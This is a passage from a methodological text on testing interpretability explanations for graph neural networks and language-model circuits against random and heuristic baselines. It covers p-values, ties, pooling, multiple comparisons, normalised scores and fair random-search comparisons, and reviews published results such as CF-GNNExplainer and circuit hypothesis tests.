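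When an experimenter samples from a small set of masks, some draws will repeat and some may be the explanation itself. The formula then slightly overstates the p-value. In an example from Phipson and Smyth with 252 possible outcomes and 100 draws, none scoring as high as the observed result, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact value is 0.0080.

Fitting a smooth curve to a few draws can give p-values below the floor set by the number of draws, but they are accurate only if the curve matches the distribution of scores. Geirnaert and colleagues do this successfully for correlations, which closely follow a normal distribution after a standard transformation. Mask scores may not follow one. In the 12-edge example they take only four values, and an explanation with all three relevant edges scores 3.3 standard deviations above the average random mask. A normal curve gives it a p-value of 0.00045,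 about a tenth of the true value of 1/220.

### Ties

If T is validity, each mask scores 1 or 0, so all successful masks tie. In the 12-edge graph, if losing any one relevant edge changes the prediction, a successful explanation gets p ≈ 0.62, the chance rate calculated earlier. Counting ties against the explanation keeps the test statistically valid but makes it harder to pass. A finer score, such as the fall in probability, removes many ties.

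Ties in the explainer's scores are easier to miss. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compare the ten highest-scoring attention heads in different versions of a model. The overlap is high when a fixed rule decides between heads with equal scores, but falls sharply when the choice is random. A graph explainer that gives many edges the same score has a similar problem, because the order of the edges in the data file may decide which ones enter the mask. If a benchmark lists the edges of its motif first, the explainer could select them because of that order alone. Breaking the explainer's ties at random several times and averaging the results avoids this.

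### Pooling over many graphs

Researchers usually want to know whether an explainer works across a dataset, and they could average its raw scores over all the graphs. But a score of 0.3 may be exceptional in one graph and ordinary in another. Converting each explanation to its percentile among its own controls puts the graphs on a common scale:

percentile = (draws that score lower + half the draws that tie) / B

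Under the null hypothesis, and without ties, the percentile has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The mean over 100 independent graphs therefore has a standard error of 0.29/√100 = 0.029. An observed mean of 0.60 is about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The mean can differ significantly from 0.5 even if few of the individual graphs give a significant result.

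Pooling results across graphs requires few draws per graph. For 100 graphs, the standard error of the mean percentile is 0.030 with 19 draws per graph and 0.05 with one. A single draw can never give a significant result for one graph, but a mean percentile of 0.60 over 100 graphs with one draw each would still be two standard errors above chance. When each model run takes a lot of compute, adding graphs is usually better than adding draws.

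The calculation assumes that the graphs are independent, but target nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods are not, and neither are near-identical molecules. In the extreme case, where 100 target nodes come from ten regions and all nodes in a region have the same percentile, the standard error is 0.091, about three times the value for independent graphs. Averaging the percentiles within each region and treating the ten averages as the data corrects for this.

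Counting half of the ties keeps the mean at 0.5 under the null hypothesis. It also reduces the spread, so a standard error of 0.029 is then conservative. However, ties limit how high the percentile can go. With validity as the score and a chance rate of 62%, a successful explanation reaches only 0.69, so a mean of 0.69 could mean that every explanation succeeded.

One can instead draw one random mask for every graph, average T over the dataset, and repeat this B times. The explainer's own average gets a p-value from its rank among these B averages. This method tests the average effect in its original units, but a few graphs with large effects can dominate the average.

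A nonsignificant result is informative only if the test could have detected an advantage large enough to matter. With 100 graphs and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true mean percentile of about 0.57, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report this kind of limit for their null result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input they came from, and their test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

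### Comparing several explainers

Two explainers that run on the same graphs should be compared with a paired test. Suppose explainer A changes the prediction for 60 of 100 graphs and explainer B for 50. The test uses only the graphs where one succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which explainer is better. If A alone succeeds on 15 graphs and B alone on 5, a two-sided sign test (which computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven) gives p = 0.04. If A alone succeeds on 30 and B alone on 20, the totals are the same but p = 0.20. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the totals.

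Testing more explainers makes a lucky result more likely. If seven explainers are all no better than chance and the tests are independent, at least one will reach p ≤ 0.05 about 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007. Because the number of draws limits how small p can be, an explainer needs at least 139 draws to pass this threshold. Testing the same seven explainers on five datasets makes 35 tests, which raises the minimum to 699 draws.

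*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a well-known example of failing to correct for multiple comparisons. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the many small regions in the scan found some that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

### When the model's output is random

A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose rerunning an unmodified prompt changes the answer 15% of the time. A mask with no effect would then seem to succeed 15% of the time. An experimenter can measure this rate by rerunning the unmodified prompt, and should report it next to the results for random masks.

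To reduce the noise, the experimenter can generate several answers for each mask, for example ten, and use the proportion that differ from the original answer as T. The explanation and every control need the same number of answers, because otherwise some scores are noisier than others and the masks are no longer interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Extra answers do not count as extra draws. With two random masks, p cannot fall below 0.33 even if each mask gets 50 answers.

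When an explainer selects a mask for its effect in one set of answers, some of that effect is probably luck. Scoring the mask again on fresh answers removes this advantage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, take a similar precaution with their inputs. They extract circuits using 1,000 examples and measure the effect of removing those circuits on 200 others. Separate examples matter because the importance scores behind a circuit vary with the inputs sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that papers on circuits seldom report this uncertainty.

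### How large the advantage is

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the advantage. A mean percentile of 0.52 over 10,000 graphs is about seven standard errors above chance, yet the explainer's masks are barely better than random ones. It is therefore useful to report a normalised score as well:

normalised score = (T of explanation − average T of random masks) / (T of best known mask − average T of random masks)

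An explanation scores 0 if it does as well as the average random mask, 1 if it matches the best known mask, and below 0 if it does worse than the average random mask.

In the 12-edge example, a random mask lowers the probability by 0.225 on average, the explanation by 0.6 and the best mask by 0.9. The normalised score is therefore 0.375/0.675 ≈ 0.56. If the same three relevant edges were in a pool of 60, the random average would be 0.045 and the score 0.65. The two scores are similar, but p falls from 0.127 to 0.005 because random masks include relevant edges less often in the larger pool.

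The lower reference point has to be measured because random circuits can score above 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a normalised measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The chance level was much less of a concern in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared discovered circuits with circuits made of random edges in four language models. The gap was between 85.6% and 93.5% at the size where each discovered circuit first recovered 85% of the full model's performance.

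The upper reference point matters when comparing models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines a common score that averages the fall in a model's output as more input features are removed. The highest and lowest possible scores differ between models, so raw scores can rank models misleadingly. The paper therefore rescales scores between these two limits. Its lower limit is the worst possible result, whereas the normalised score above starts from the average random mask, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

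In small graphs, complete enumeration finds the best mask. In larger graphs, the best known mask is only the best that any method has found, and every positive score falls if someone finds a better one. All explainers in a comparison should therefore share the same reference mask. The score also becomes unstable when the best mask is barely better than the average one, because the denominator is then close to zero. To reduce this instability, the experimenter can sum the numerators and denominators separately over all graphs before dividing.

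### A test of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied this kind of test to circuits from earlier research. They represent a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and other layers, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. To remove an edge, they usually replace what it carries with the value from an altered input, such as a sentence with different names. For the induction circuit, they replace it with zero.

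They tested six circuits. Two are synthetic, in models built to contain a known circuit. Researchers found the other four in trained models:

- **Induction:** repeating the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- **Indirect object identification:** working out which of two people receives something.
- **Greater-than:** completing a range of years with a later year.
- **Docstring:** predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

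Three strict tests evaluate the circuit without comparing it with random circuits of the same size. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its original performance. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges in the circuit by comparing each one with an edge from a randomly added path.

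The other two tests do use random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones. To draw a random circuit, Shi and colleagues take random walks from the model's input to its output and combine the paths until they have at least the required number of edges. This guarantees that every edge lies on a path from input to output, but it does not make all circuits of that size equally likely.

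The test compares the candidate with 100 random circuits and uses a binomial test at the 0.05 level to check whether it beats more than 90% of all such circuits. To pass, the candidate must win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons. The rank p-value also requires 96 wins, but the two thresholds diverge as the number of draws grows. With 10,000 draws, the binomial test requires about 90.5% wins and the rank test about 95%. A circuit that truly beats 93% of random circuits would therefore pass the binomial test and fail the rank test.

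| Test | Synthetic | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Removal, against random circuits outside the candidate | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removal, against random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

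The paper gives conflicting results on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. In the equivalence test, the four discovered circuits outperformed the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs, compared with the roughly 50% expected of an equivalent circuit.

In the last two rows, the choice of control changes the result. The docstring circuit passes against random circuits that share none of its edges but fails against ordinary random circuits of the same size, which may share some.

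In the sufficiency test, the indirect object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks". That seems fair, though a circuit that outperformed random circuits was not necessarily efficient. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, with little loss.

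One result counts against relying on removal alone. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, removing the candidate circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when values from an altered input replaced the original ones, but not when zeros did, so it seems to be an artefact of the removal method.

The paper also makes the mistake that Phipson and Smyth warn about. It calculates the p-value for its independence test as b/B and reports a value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit. The correct formula would give at least 1/(B + 1), but using it would not change the conclusion unless B was very small.

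Later papers have built on these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls them the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, which includes tests against randomised networks. Li and Subramani remove circuits for six tasks from five language models and compare each removal with removing a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in number and type. Their effect size is the difference between the two resulting accuracies, divided by the model's original accuracy.

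Circuits made of whole components clearly beat this control on most tasks. But when Li and Subramani removed a different task's circuit, accuracy fell nearly as much as when they removed the task's own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. The whole-component circuits therefore contained parts that matter more than random ones, but many tasks need most of those parts. A similar check for graphs would compare an explanation with explanations of other predictions by the same model, if the masks can be transferred.

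Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues' finding that many published circuits fail strict tests. They also show that a high rank does not make a circuit unique. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using inputs with common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

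They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the connections the method selected, can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many studies score circuits this way. Scoring random circuits the same way would raise their results too, and could hide a real difference between them and the discovered circuit.

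## Random masking used as a search method

An experimenter can measure chance performance by counting how often random masks change the prediction. Many papers on graph counterfactuals instead use random masks as a search method, trying up to several hundred on each input and keeping the smallest one that changes the prediction. This random search is a baseline for the explainer's ability to find small changes, and it can succeed on nearly every input even if a typical random mask almost never changes the prediction.

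### One draw and the best of many

Suppose a single random mask changes the prediction with probability q. If the draws are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the search succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

Even if each random mask has only a q = 0.01 chance of succeeding, a search over K = 500 independent masks finds at least one that succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

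| Chance that one mask works (q) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A search that succeeds on every input reveals little about q, the chance that a single random mask succeeds, which could be 2% or 90%. An experimenter who records the result of every draw, not only the best one, can measure both q and the search's success rate from the same model runs.

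The formula applies to one input at a time. If q is 0.02 for half the inputs and zero for the rest, the average q is 0.01, but no number of draws can raise the success rate above 50%.

The same reasoning applies to graded scores. In the earlier 12-edge example, 12.7% of random masks lowered the model's probability at least as much as the explanation did. The best of ten random masks does so 74% of the time, so an explainer that tested ten masks before choosing this one did no better than a random search would. The 12.7% still measures how unusual the mask is among masks of its size, however the explainer found it.

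### CF-GNNExplainer against random search

Lucic and colleagues included a random search in their experiment when they introduced CF-GNNExplainer. Besides Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes, they used Tree-Grid, which attaches three-by-three grids with 12 edges to a binary tree. Each dataset's model predicts whether a node belongs to a motif, and the BA-Shapes model also predicts whether the node is at the top, middle or bottom of the house-shaped motif. All three models classified at least 87% of the test nodes correctly.

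CF-GNNExplainer took 500 gradient steps for each node and tested one mask on the model at each step. There were four baselines:

- **RANDOM** gives every edge a random number between −1 and 1 and converts the numbers into a mask by the explainer's own rounding rule. It repeats this K times, where K is also the explainer's number of steps, and keeps the smallest mask that works.
- **1HOP** keeps the edges among the target and its direct neighbours and deletes the rest of the neighbourhood.
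- **RM-1HOP** does the reverse, deleting the edges among the target and its direct neighbours.
- **GNNExplainer** selects the S edges most relevant to the original prediction, and the experimenters delete them.

| Dataset | Method | Predictions changed | Mean edges deleted | Share of edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | RANDOM | 100% | 4.70 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| | 1HOP | 68% | 15.64 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
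| | RM-1HOP | 54% | 2.11 | 0.89 | – |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 79% | 2.09 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Tree-Grid | RANDOM | 100% | 9.06 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| | 1HOP | 68% | 29.30 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| | RM-1HOP | 39% | 2.27 | 0.92 | – |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 93% | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes | RANDOM | 100% | 503.31 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| | 1HOP | 40% | 504.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| | RM-1HOP | 79% | 10.56 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 61% | 2.39 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

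RANDOM changed the prediction for every node, while CF-GNNExplainer failed to change it for 21%, 7% and 39% of nodes on the three datasets. CF-GNNExplainer's masks were far smaller, however, and Lucic and colleagues conclude that RANDOM's counterfactuals are "not very minimal or accurate".

Accuracy is calculated only for nodes that the model predicts to be in a motif. Lucic and colleagues define it as the share of explanations that lie entirely inside motifs, but masks of about 500 edges could hardly score 0.17 under that definition. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* describes it as the share of deleted edges that belong to a motif, which fits the numbers better. RM-1HOP has no score on the two tree datasets because it never changed the prediction for a motif node there.

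The RANDOM rows are useful for judging accuracy too. An accuracy of 0.96 is a large improvement on RANDOM's 0.17 in BA-Shapes, but a much smaller one on its 0.77 in Tree-Grid. GNNExplainer is less accurate than RANDOM on Tree-Cycles at every size:

| Edges deleted (S) | Tree-Cycles: changed | Accuracy | Tree-Grid: changed | Accuracy | BA-Shapes: changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.61 | 31% | 0.79 | 10% | 0.52 |
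| 2 | 41% | 0.54 | 49% | 0.78 | 15% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.51 | 54% | 0.79 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.48 | 58% | 0.79 | 17% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.46 | 60% | 0.79 | 19% | 0.27 |
| Motif size (6, 12 or 6) | 45% | 0.46 | 65% | 0.74 | 18% | 0.24 |

RANDOM has an advantage here because it keeps only masks that worked, and those probably contain more motif edges than a typical random mask. The comparison of success rates is also uneven. GNNExplainer changed 41% of the predictions on Tree-Cycles with two edges deleted, compared with 79% for CF-GNNExplainer at about the same size. But GNNExplainer had one attempt per node at each size, while CF-GNNExplainer had 500. As Lucic and colleagues point out, GNNExplainer was never meant to produce counterfactuals.

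### Why the random masks were so large

The rounding rule deletes an edge when its random number is negative. If the numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, RANDOM deletes each edge with probability one half. In a neighbourhood of m edges, a draw deletes m/2 edges on average, with a standard deviation of √m/2.

The average neighbourhood in BA-Shapes has about 1,106 edges, which gives a mean of 553 and a standard deviation of 16.6. The smallest of 500 such draws should be about three standard deviations below the mean:

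553 − 3.04 × 16.6 ≈ 503

Lucic and colleagues report 503.31 edges. The calculation matches this figure so closely partly by luck, because neighbourhoods vary in size and it assumes that most draws change the prediction. But it uses no information about which edges matter to the model. The gap between 503 edges and 2.39 mostly reflects the sampler, which has less than a 1 in 10^300 chance of deleting three edges or fewer from a neighbourhood of this size.

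The same calculation gives about 3 edges for Tree-Cycles and 8 for Tree-Grid, somewhat below the reported 4.70 and 9.06. Fewer of the random masks probably changed the prediction on these datasets, so the smallest one that did was larger than the smallest one drawn.

A fixed-size control would delete as many random edges as the explainer did for the same node. Suppose the explainer deletes two edges from a BA-Shapes neighbourhood of 1,106 edges. If losing any one of the six motif edges changes the prediction, a random pair changes it 1.1% of the time, and at least one of 500 random pairs does so 99.6% of the time. If only one particular pair works, each random draw has a 1 in 611,065 chance of finding it, and 500 draws find it less than 0.1% of the time. RANDOM can't show whether a two-edge mask is easy or very hard to find by luck because it never tests masks that small.

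An average Tree-Cycles neighbourhood has 19 edges, so an experimenter could try all 19 single edges and all 171 pairs. Testing these 190 masks takes less than half of CF-GNNExplainer's 500 steps and is certain to find a mask of one or two edges that changes the prediction, if one exists.

### Averages over different nodes

In the results table, RANDOM's mean size includes every node, while CF-GNNExplainer's leaves out the nodes where it failed. If those nodes need larger masks, leaving them out makes CF-GNNExplainer's mean look better.

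*Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* calls CF-GNNExplainer's small explanation sizes deceptive for this reason. The paper repeats the comparison on motif nodes only. RANDOM again changed every prediction on the three synthetic datasets, while CF-GNNExplainer failed to change 49%, 10% and 37% of them. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer deleted an average of 1.05 edges where it succeeded. When restricted to deletions, the paper's own explainer, InduCE, changed every prediction and deleted an average of 1.40 edges.

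If InduCE also needed an average of 1.05 edges for the nodes that CF-GNNExplainer solved, it needed about 1.8 for the nodes that CF-GNNExplainer missed. On this rough estimate, the missed nodes were harder, but many of them had a solution of one or two edges, which trying every edge and every pair of edges would have found.

RANDOM does not always outperform other explainers. On a network of Amazon products, where an edge joins products that customers often buy together, neither RANDOM nor CF-GNNExplainer changed any predictions. CF², which also only deletes edges, changed 40% of predictions, with an average of 13.7 deletions. If a prediction changes only when 14 particular edges are all deleted, a sampler that deletes each edge with probability one half will delete all 14 once in 16,384 draws on average. With 500 draws, it would succeed only 3% of the time.

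### Random steps in one direction

A random search can also alter a single graph step by step. *CLEAR* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a baseline that makes up to 150 random changes to a graph's structure and stops once the model gives the desired label. One variant only inserts edges, and another only removes them. Each step builds on the last, so the graphs are not independent draws and the best-of-K formula does not apply. The paper's own explainer, also called CLEAR, is a trained generator that produces a whole new graph.

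The table shows the share of attempts that reached the desired label on one synthetic dataset and two real ones (molecules and film collaborations). The labels for the real datasets are simulated. MEG is an explainer based on reinforcement learning.

| Method | Community | Ogbg-molhiv | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Random insertions | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Random removals | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
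| GNNExplainer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| MEG | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| CLEAR | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The structure of the Community dataset may explain why the random methods stay near one half. Each graph has two groups of ten nodes, and its label depends on whether the average degree in the first group exceeds about 2. Inserting edges can only raise that average and removing them can only lower it, so each variant can solve only the graphs on one side of the threshold. Allowing both insertions and removals may not help. If each step picks a random pair of nodes and adds or removes the edge between them, it usually adds one, because most pairs in a sparse graph are not joined. Taking more steps in the same direction wouldn't solve the remaining graphs.

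On the Ogbg-molhiv molecules, CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.54, hardly better than the 0.48 for random changes, which had a standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated runs. CLEAR scored much higher, at 0.98, but it can also change node features, which the random baselines can't. Its advantage may therefore come from a better search, a wider choice of edits, or both.

### iRand and the number of edits

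De Sanctis and colleagues compare XPlore with five published explainers and a random method called iRand on 18 datasets of whole graphs. iRand produced the random success rates quoted earlier for AIDS, MUTAG, COX2 and MSRC. They ran it with an edge perturbation probability of 0.01 and 3 iterations.

iRand evidently calls the model more than once per iteration. De Sanctis and colleagues list an average of 10.7 model calls on Tree-Cycles and about 22 on COX2, even though iRand runs for only three iterations. Its success rate is therefore the result of a small search and overstates what a single random edit would achieve. If every COX2 molecule had the same chance q of success per attempt, and iRand made 22 independent attempts on each, a success rate of 69.8% would imply a q of only about 5%.

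On COX2, iRand did much better than four of the published explainers. CF² reached 24.2%, and CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR and D4Explainer each reached 22.1% (103 of 467 molecules), so those three may well have succeeded on the same molecules. iRand did badly elsewhere, with no successes on AIDS or on Twitter, where each graph represents the words in a tweet.

Whether iRand can add edges matters for this comparison, because an explainer that only deletes edges searches a smaller space. De Sanctis and colleagues do not specify which edits it makes. They cite *Are Generative-Based Graph Counterfactual Explainers Worth It?* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, 2025) for the method. That paper, from a 2023 workshop, compares generative explainers with search-based and heuristic ones.

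The size of the edits suggests that iRand alters about 1% of all node pairs, not 1% of existing edges. On Tree-Cycles, a successful iRand edit changes about 3.5 items on average, which is far more than 1% of the graph's 28 edges but close to 1% of its 378 node pairs. On COX2, the average is about 7.4 items, in molecules with about 43 edges and 830 pairs. If so, most of iRand's edits are additions.

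Allowing edge additions makes a large difference on COX2. A version of XPlore that can add and delete edges but not change features reached 99.4%, compared with 22.1% for CF-GNNExplainer, which can only delete edges. iRand's lead over CF-GNNExplainer may therefore come from the edits it can make. That would not explain its lead over CLEAR, which can also add edges.

The same hypothesis would account for many of iRand's failures:

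| Dataset | Mean nodes per graph | 1% of node pairs | iRand | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0% | 38.8% | 50.7% |
| AIDS | 15.7 | 1.2 | 0% | 0.1% | 32.3% |
| MUTAG | 17.9 | 1.5 | 2.7% | 10.1% | 67.6% |
| Tree-Cycles | 28.0 | 3.8 | 27.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 8.3 | 69.8% | 22.1% | 99.4% |
| BA-Shapes | 64.0 | 20 | 50.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 27 | 4.6% | 52.7% | 100% |
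| MSRC | 77.5 | 30 | 95.7% | 90.9% | 100% |

Changing 1% of the node pairs in a four-node tweet graph almost always means changing nothing, so a success rate of zero doesn't show how the model responds to random edits. Of the 18 datasets, seven have graphs that average fewer than 25 nodes, and iRand's success rate was below 7% on all of them. It was at least 18% on ten of the other 11. The exception is COLLAB, whose graphs average almost 2,500 edges, so 27 changes are a small disturbance.

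### Rules for a fair search comparison

A random search and the explainer it is compared with should have the same edits available. A larger set of edits contains more solutions but can make them harder to find. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* counts about 17 possible additions for every possible deletion on Tree-Cycles and 66 on BA-Shapes. When the paper's experiments allowed CF-GNNExplainer to add edges, it no longer changed any prediction on the two tree datasets, and its successful edits on BA-Shapes averaged 6,315 edges. A random search has the same difficulty, because uniform draws from all possible edits would be almost entirely additions. It is better to draw additions and deletions separately, in the numbers that the explainer used.

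Random search and the explainer it is compared with should also make the same number of model queries. Published query counts are hard to use for matching them. For CLEAR on Tree-Cycles, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo, in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*, list about 4,342 calls per graph, while De Sanctis and colleagues list zero. The datasets differ somewhat, but the two counts must also be defined differently. A usable count would cover every run of the model, including those behind gradient steps, and would separately list queries made while training the explainer. Running time is a useful second measure. Ma and colleagues report 25 seconds per Community graph for CF-GNNExplainer and 0.2 seconds for random changes, so more than 100 random searches could run in the time CF-GNNExplainer takes to produce one explanation.

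Equal query budgets matter most when the explainer samples at random. RSGG-CE, the explainer in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*, learns a probability for every possible edge. It first samples the graph's existing edges with these probabilities, then considers the missing edges one at a time, querying the model after each until the prediction changes. On Tree-Cycles it succeeded for 88.5% of graphs, with an average of 122 queries. The natural control would run the same procedure with uninformative probabilities and the same query limit. The paper's main comparison includes four other explainers but not this control, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the learned probabilities.

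Tuning also counts towards a method's search budget. Lucic and colleagues tried several optimisers, step sizes and numbers of steps for their explainer and chose the setting that produced the most counterfactuals. RANDOM's probability of deleting an edge matters at least as much, but it stayed at one half. Lowering it to 2/1,106 on BA-Shapes would have produced masks that delete about two edges.

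Both methods have to be tested on the same inputs because success rates depend heavily on them. CF-GNNExplainer changed 79% of the predictions on Tree-Cycles in the original experiment but 51% in the later one, which used only motif nodes. Mean sizes should cover only the inputs that both methods solved and appear alongside the number of inputs each method missed.

Validity and size are best reported together, as the share of all inputs for which a method finds a successful mask of at most k edges, for each k. A miss counts as a failure at every size, so a method can't improve its curve by returning no mask for hard inputs. On BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer's curve would rise within the first few edges and level off at 61%. RANDOM's would reach 100%, but only at several hundred edges. When two curves cross like this, the better method depends on how large a change the user will accept.

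## Masks chosen by simple rules such as attention, distance and degree

A random mask can be easy to beat even when it matches the explanation's size. In *RACE* (2026), which explains models for graphs with several types of nodes and edges, deleting about 5% of the nearby edges at random changed only 0.9% to 2.8% of predictions. An explainer could beat that by following a simple rule, such as deleting edges attached to the target. A heuristic mask is chosen by such a rule, and comparing an explanation with it tests whether the explainer improves on a rule that already does better than chance.

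| Rule | Edges to delete | Hypothesis | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | The k edges with the largest attention weights | Edges with large weights matter most | One model run |
| Lowest attention | The k edges with the smallest attention weights | Edges with small weights hardly matter | One model run |
| Distance | The k edges nearest the target | Influence fades with distance | No model runs |
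| Degree | The k edges at the best-connected nodes | Hubs matter most | No model runs |
| Personalised PageRank | The k edges that random walks from the target visit most | Influence depends on both distance and connections | No model runs |
| Gradient | The k edges with the largest positive gradients | The effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of deletion | One run forwards and one backwards |
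| One edge at a time | The k edges whose separate removal lowers the output most | Edges act independently | m + 1 runs for m edges |

A simple rule should produce a separate mask for each input, the same size as the explanation. The gradient rule in *RACE* deletes the same edges for every input, the top 5% overall. *RACE* treats this as a diagnostic and does not count it among the methods its explainer beats.

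### Distance, degree and personalised PageRank

Rules that use only the graph give the same mask for every model, trained or untrained. If an explainer does no better than one of these rules, its success may come from the graph's structure alone.

The distance rule deletes the k edges closest to the target, and there are usually ties. If the target has six edges and k is three, 20 masks fit the rule equally well, so it is best to average over several of them. The rule then becomes a random control restricted to the target's own edges. RM-1HOP, which Lucic and colleagues tested, is a similar rule with no limit on the number of edges deleted.

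The degree rule can fail badly because many models scale messages by degree. In a graph convolutional network, the weight of an edge between nodes u and v is

1 / √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1))

where d is a node's degree. An edge between two nodes of degree 99 has a weight of 0.01, while an edge between two nodes of degree 3 has a weight of 0.25. Deleting edges between hubs may therefore do less than deleting random edges, unless those edges connect large parts of the graph to the target.

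Personalised PageRank combines distance and degree. A walker starts at the target and at each step jumps back to it with a fixed probability or otherwise moves to a random neighbour. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. In a chain of three nodes with the target at one end and a return probability of 0.2, the scores are 0.38 for the target, 0.44 for the middle node and 0.18 for the far end. The middle node scores highest because it has two neighbours. An edge's score can be the average of the scores of its two nodes, which gives 0.41 for the edge at the target and 0.31 for the other.

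### Attention

A graph attention network learns how much weight each node gives to each neighbour's message, and the weights at a node add up to 1. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) uses two baselines for scoring edges. One averages an edge's attention weights over all layers and attention heads (parallel sets of weights), and the other gives each edge a random score between 0 and 1.

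Averaging does not account for an edge's route to the target. If an edge two hops away has a weight of 0.9 but its message reaches the target only through a second edge with a weight of 0.1, the first edge's share of the target's input is about 0.09. An averaging rule would still rank the first edge above the second.

The test in that paper sets an edge's raw attention score to zero before the network converts the scores into weights, rather than deleting the edge. With raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, three neighbours have weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Setting the first score to zero gives all three a weight of 1/3, so the first edge still carries a third of the message. Results from this test are therefore not comparable with results from deletion.

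The best-known comparison of attention with random removal is in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), a study of text classifiers trained to assign topics to questions and star ratings to reviews. An attention layer gives each word or sentence a weight and adds up their weighted representations. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Deleting an edge in a graph attention network has a similar effect on the weights at a node, but in every layer.

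The first test removed a single attention weight, either the highest or one chosen at random from the others. The table covers the models that apply attention to whole sentences after a recurrent encoder, a network that reads the text in sequence.

| Dataset | Average sentences | Highest weight changes label | Random weight changes label | Only highest does | Only random does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
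| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 8.9% | 1.9% |

Removing the item chosen by attention changes the label two to five times as often as removing one chosen at random, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changes it. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the label.

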